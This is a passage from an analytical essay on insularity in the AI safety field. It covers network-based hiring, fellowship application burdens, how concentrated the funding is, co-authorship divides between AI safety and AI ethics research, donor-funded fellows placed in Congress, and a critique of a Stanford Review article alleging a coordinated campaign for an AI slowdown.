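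Adam joined a reading group at Harvard, where he made most of his close friends. At one of its retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He applied to MATS, did the fellowship at Redwood and still works there. Bergal presents these stories as successes, and they may well be, but they also suggest that an equally able student with no such group nearby would have had fewer chances.

Some employers say they prefer to hire people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that a stranger means extra work because "now I have to vet you". Hiring acquaintances saves time for an organisation with two or three staff.

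The larger fellowships rely on formal tests, which *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes from the applicant's side. MATS required two references. The general application took yeedrag four hours, applications to particular mentors took 13, and a coding test and a work test took another five. After those 22 hours, yeedrag got no offer. Tests like these let applicants without contacts in the field show their ability, which a system of personal introductions doesn't. But someone already at a good university can find two references more easily, and not everyone can spare 22 unpaid hours.

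*The Cost of a Closed Loop* describes how the process can look to someone who keeps failing, in this case a designer. One organisation rejected the designer three times in nine months. Meanwhile, its fundraising material featured a product the designer had built independently, and one of its leaders later asked the designer to volunteer as a graphic designer. An AI safety course rejected the designer and suggested its version for people with no technical background, which also rejected them two days after they applied. Another programme reversed its decision when the designer asked for feedback, and never explained why.

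The account is one-sided, and the organisations can't respond because the designer doesn't name them. Programmes that reject more than nine in ten applicants will reject many good ones, sometimes repeatedly. The reversal is more revealing because it suggests that an email could decide a borderline case. An applicant with a friend on the staff is more likely to send such an email, or to learn that it might work.

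The best defence of these networks is that every young field has them. Few people worked on AI safety for about a decade, so they know each other, hire each other and sometimes marry each other. Academics do the same, and call the difficulty couples have in finding two jobs in one place the "two-body problem". Close networks also work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 21 July, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page investigation five weeks later, on 26 August. It would have been hard to assemble a team of strangers, establish trust with OpenAI and finish such a report in that time.

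The need for speed is a good reason to rely on acquaintances in an emergency, but a weaker one when choosing 100 fellows four months in advance. MATS or a similar programme could have a second group of assessors score applications without seeing names, universities or references, then check how many of the same people would be selected.

### How far does one funder's opinion decide?

Coefficient Giving provides more than half of documented AI safety funding, and the people it funds are often close to its staff. Transformer uses METR as an example. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. It has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. Christiano's wife, Ajeya Cotra, was a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving before joining METR. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such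 ties in good faith. The ties still create the appearance of a conflict of interest and make it awkward to tell a funder that a friend's project is poor.

The anonymous critics of 2023 thought the effect on debate was severe. They distinguished "shallow" criticism, which suggests technical improvements in the movement's own language, from "deep" criticism, which questions its basic methods or its leaders. They wrote that the movement welcomed shallow criticism, but that people kept deep criticism to themselves because there were so few funders and the funders all knew each other. Grantmakers had promised that critics could speak freely. The critics believed they meant it, but didn't think a promise was enough to risk their careers on, so they left their names off.

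Their best example is an entry in a contest that paid people to criticise effective altruism. It warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The entrant used a pseudonym out of fear for their career, and the entry won nothing. Readers heavily downvoted a related comment that gave reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, and its writer eventually deleted it. FTX collapsed a few months later. The warning stands out in hindsight because it came true when many others didn't, but it also concerned the movement's second-largest donor, and the people best placed to investigate it depended on his money.

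The same episode supports the defence, because few movements pay strangers to criticise them. Coefficient Giving's stated wish to recruit critics as well as partners also supports it, as does its funding of Transformer, which published the long article on insularity. But it is easier to tolerate an unwelcome article than to give $5 million to a research group that thinks the funder's whole strategy is mistaken. Coefficient Giving could answer the charge most directly by listing grants of that kind.

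Other sources of money bring their own constraints. Universities give researchers more freedom but can't afford the computing power to train the most advanced models. AI companies can, but a former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for unflattering implications and whose comments were mostly about appearances. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to publish claims about AI's benefits than about its dangers. A nonprofit funded by donations may be the freest place to study the risks of a company's models.

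Some critics make a much broader charge about the movement's money. In a 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Timnit Gebru argued that effective altruism had influenced the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems. Émile Torres, who later wrote a paper with Gebru, developed the argument in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Torres traced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to a set of futurist beliefs that includes effective altruism, and thought almost nobody would be discussing artificial general intelligence without those beliefs.

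Oliver Habryka closed the Lightcone Offices partly because he believed something similar, so the suspicion isn't confined to outsiders. The charge applies mainly to the movement's early ideas and to the people who founded the companies. DeepMind is older than any of the fellowships. Google, whose researchers introduced the design behind today's language models in 2017, had ordinary commercial reasons to build them. Torres also accepts that many employees of these companies don't hold those beliefs. The charge would apply to today's programmes if they sent many people to build more powerful models, but judging by the available numbers, few fellows seem to go straight into that work.

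### Does the field keep outsiders out?

The best data on whether the field is insular compare AI safety with AI ethics, which studies harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on the two subjects from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. They selected papers using keywords and a language model, then used keywords to label each paper as safety, ethics or mixed.

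Among authors with at least two papers, about 83% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, safety or ethics. About 74% of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher were with other safety researchers, compared with 68% for ethics. Both camps keep largely to themselves, so effective altruist money can't be the only cause of insularity.

A few people connect the two camps. More than 85% of the links between the camps came from 5% of the papers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations within one camp rose from 83% to 91%. A donor who wanted a less divided field could therefore do a lot by supporting a few dozen researchers who already work with both camps.

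These results describe published machine-learning research better than they describe the community that donors pay for. An engineer who has never heard of MATS counts as a safety researcher if their paper uses the right terms. LessWrong posts and preprints that never reached a conference don't count, although much of the donor-funded work appears in those forms. The gap between fellowship alumni and ethics researchers may therefore be wider than the map shows.

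David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and others said they were too busy. Another common answer was, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Krueger warned that academics who come across LessWrong's more eccentric claims may dismiss the whole field. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective site linked to LessWrong, admits people only after existing members have come to trust them, even if they already work in alignment.

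Programmes also recruit openly. Pivotal advertised its nine-week London fellowship, with a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, on Harvard FAS's careers site, on a page titled *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow*. Kairos has found that news of AI incidents now prompts many applications. GovAI has a public form for anyone interested, alongside another on which insiders can recommend someone. Outsiders can therefore apply, but open advertising doesn't show whether they get in as often as equally good insiders.

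Some people in the field now think it needs outsiders. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* starts from a protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 and argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Protesters and trade unions don't need a fellowship to join in. But their goals may differ from those of the people who have been running the field, and letting them in would mean sharing decisions with them as well as inviting them to events.

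### Fellows in Congress

Insularity matters more when the field's members work in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find placements in Washington. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, the Defense Department and think tanks such as the RAND Corporation. Most of the early fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology.

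Nobody disputes that Horizon used Open Philanthropy's money to pay the salaries of fellows in important Senate offices while Congress was deciding how to regulate AI. Critics infer that the fellows promote the donors' priorities. In the Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the arrangement was a conflict of interest because it let the AI industry put its own people where they might write the rules. Horizon replied that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology.

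Stretton's description fits the donors behind Horizon only loosely, since little of Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth comes from AI companies. Horizon's answer is also incomplete, because even if it ignores applicants' opinions, people who already worry about advanced AI have the most reason to apply. But a fellow works for a member of Congress, who has separate political interests and can ignore the fellow's advice. Evidence of influence would have to come from what fellows did, such as the amendments they drafted or the witnesses they suggested.

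Philanthropists paid for experts in Congress long before this. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows programme brings medical professionals to Capitol Hill for a year. Travis Moore, a former congressional aide who had been overwhelmed by technical questions, copied it when he founded TechCongress. Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) reports that TechCongress is in its eleventh year and has placed 140 technologists. About two-thirds of them went on to public service or nonprofit work, so it too is a talent pipeline. One fellow worked on expanding broadband in the Speaker's office, and another helped a Republican senator's committee renew a programme for small businesses.

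Horizon has grown faster. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), an open call at a public university in New York State, mentions more than 100 fellows and alumni after about four years. That count includes placements in agencies and think tanks, though.

The health fellowship shows that paying for experts to work in Congress is ordinary, and a foundation that pays for doctors there also has opinions about health policy. But congressional staff who doubt their visiting doctor can easily ask medical associations, hospitals, insurers and thousands of other doctors. Independent experts on the most advanced AI are scarcer, and many of those outside the AI companies depend on the same donors. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix that groups linked to effective altruism and longtermism spent $10 million a year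 on congressional fellowships, and asked how many alternative views that was crowding out.

A less flattering comparison is with the Federalist Society, the network of conservative and libertarian lawyers that grew from student chapters at American law schools. Ahmed credits the comparison to Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher who thinks effective altruism publicizes its work on animals and pandemics while its core members care most about AI. Both networks connect students, jobs and influence over policy. Lawyers in the Federalist Society usually acknowledge their membership, but Ahmed and colleagues have seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. Medical researchers have to disclose who pays them, and a similar custom in AI safety would take little effort.

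### The Stanford Review's allegations

Besides conflicts of interest, the Stanford Review's October 2026 investigation alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown of AI and used the attack on Hugging Face to launch it. The table separates what the article documents from what it concludes.

| Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|
| Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported an open letter that 1,300 AI company employees signed on 28 July. Encode's donors include the Survival and Flourishing Fund. | The movement organised the letter to create pressure for a slowdown. |
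| METR and Redwood investigated the attack, and the three experts who wrote the report had earlier ties to effective altruist groups. | The report laid the groundwork for the rest of the campaign. |
| The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon announced the resignation on X. Encode's general counsel was among the first three people to repost it. | The network ran a "premeditated media run". |

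The links in the first column are mostly plausible, and readers are entitled to know about them. The timing also suggests that Coxon planned the announcement and that a few people may have known it was coming. Such planning is normal for someone who resigns in protest and wants the public to notice, and it doesn't show that a funder or a wider network arranged the announcement.

The Stanford Review relies heavily on personal ties, including marriages and a past relationship, which show that people know each other but not what they agreed to do. Other facts fit poorly with its theory of a secret campaign. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack themselves, and the letter's organisers named the two nonprofits that had helped them. The letter had 1,300 signatories, more than the number of people who had worked full time at AI safety organisations a year earlier, so most are unlikely to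 have come through the donors' programmes. Coxon also attacked Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to effective altruism.

The article includes no reply from the people and groups it names. It accepts that a slowdown might reduce the risk, then asks what the network's "ultimate motives" are without suggesting any. The people involved have said publicly that they want slower development because they think AI could kill a great many people. They may be wrong about that, but the article gives no reason to doubt that they believe it.

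Leicht makes a more useful complaint in *The Flood*, that Washington has too few AI safety groups and that those groups use the same tactics. Leicht's example is the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would turn the most ambitious state rules for frontier AI into federal law and strengthen the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would block many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that did not mention the draft's safety measures.

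Leicht liked the draft and admits to being biased. The groups had reasons to oppose it, since they expected a better offer later and had joined child-safety campaigners, trade unions and populists of both parties to defend state laws. The field therefore has a wide range of allies in Washington. But politicians who care about AI safety and would accept a compromise have almost nobody to work with, and donors who agree with them have almost nobody to fund.

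New donors from the AI companies could make this worse by giving more to the few established groups, which are the easiest to find. Leicht wants these donors to fund new organisations with different tactics and political sympathies before the next round of legislation. Some of those organisations would oppose each other's bills, and their donors would have to accept that.
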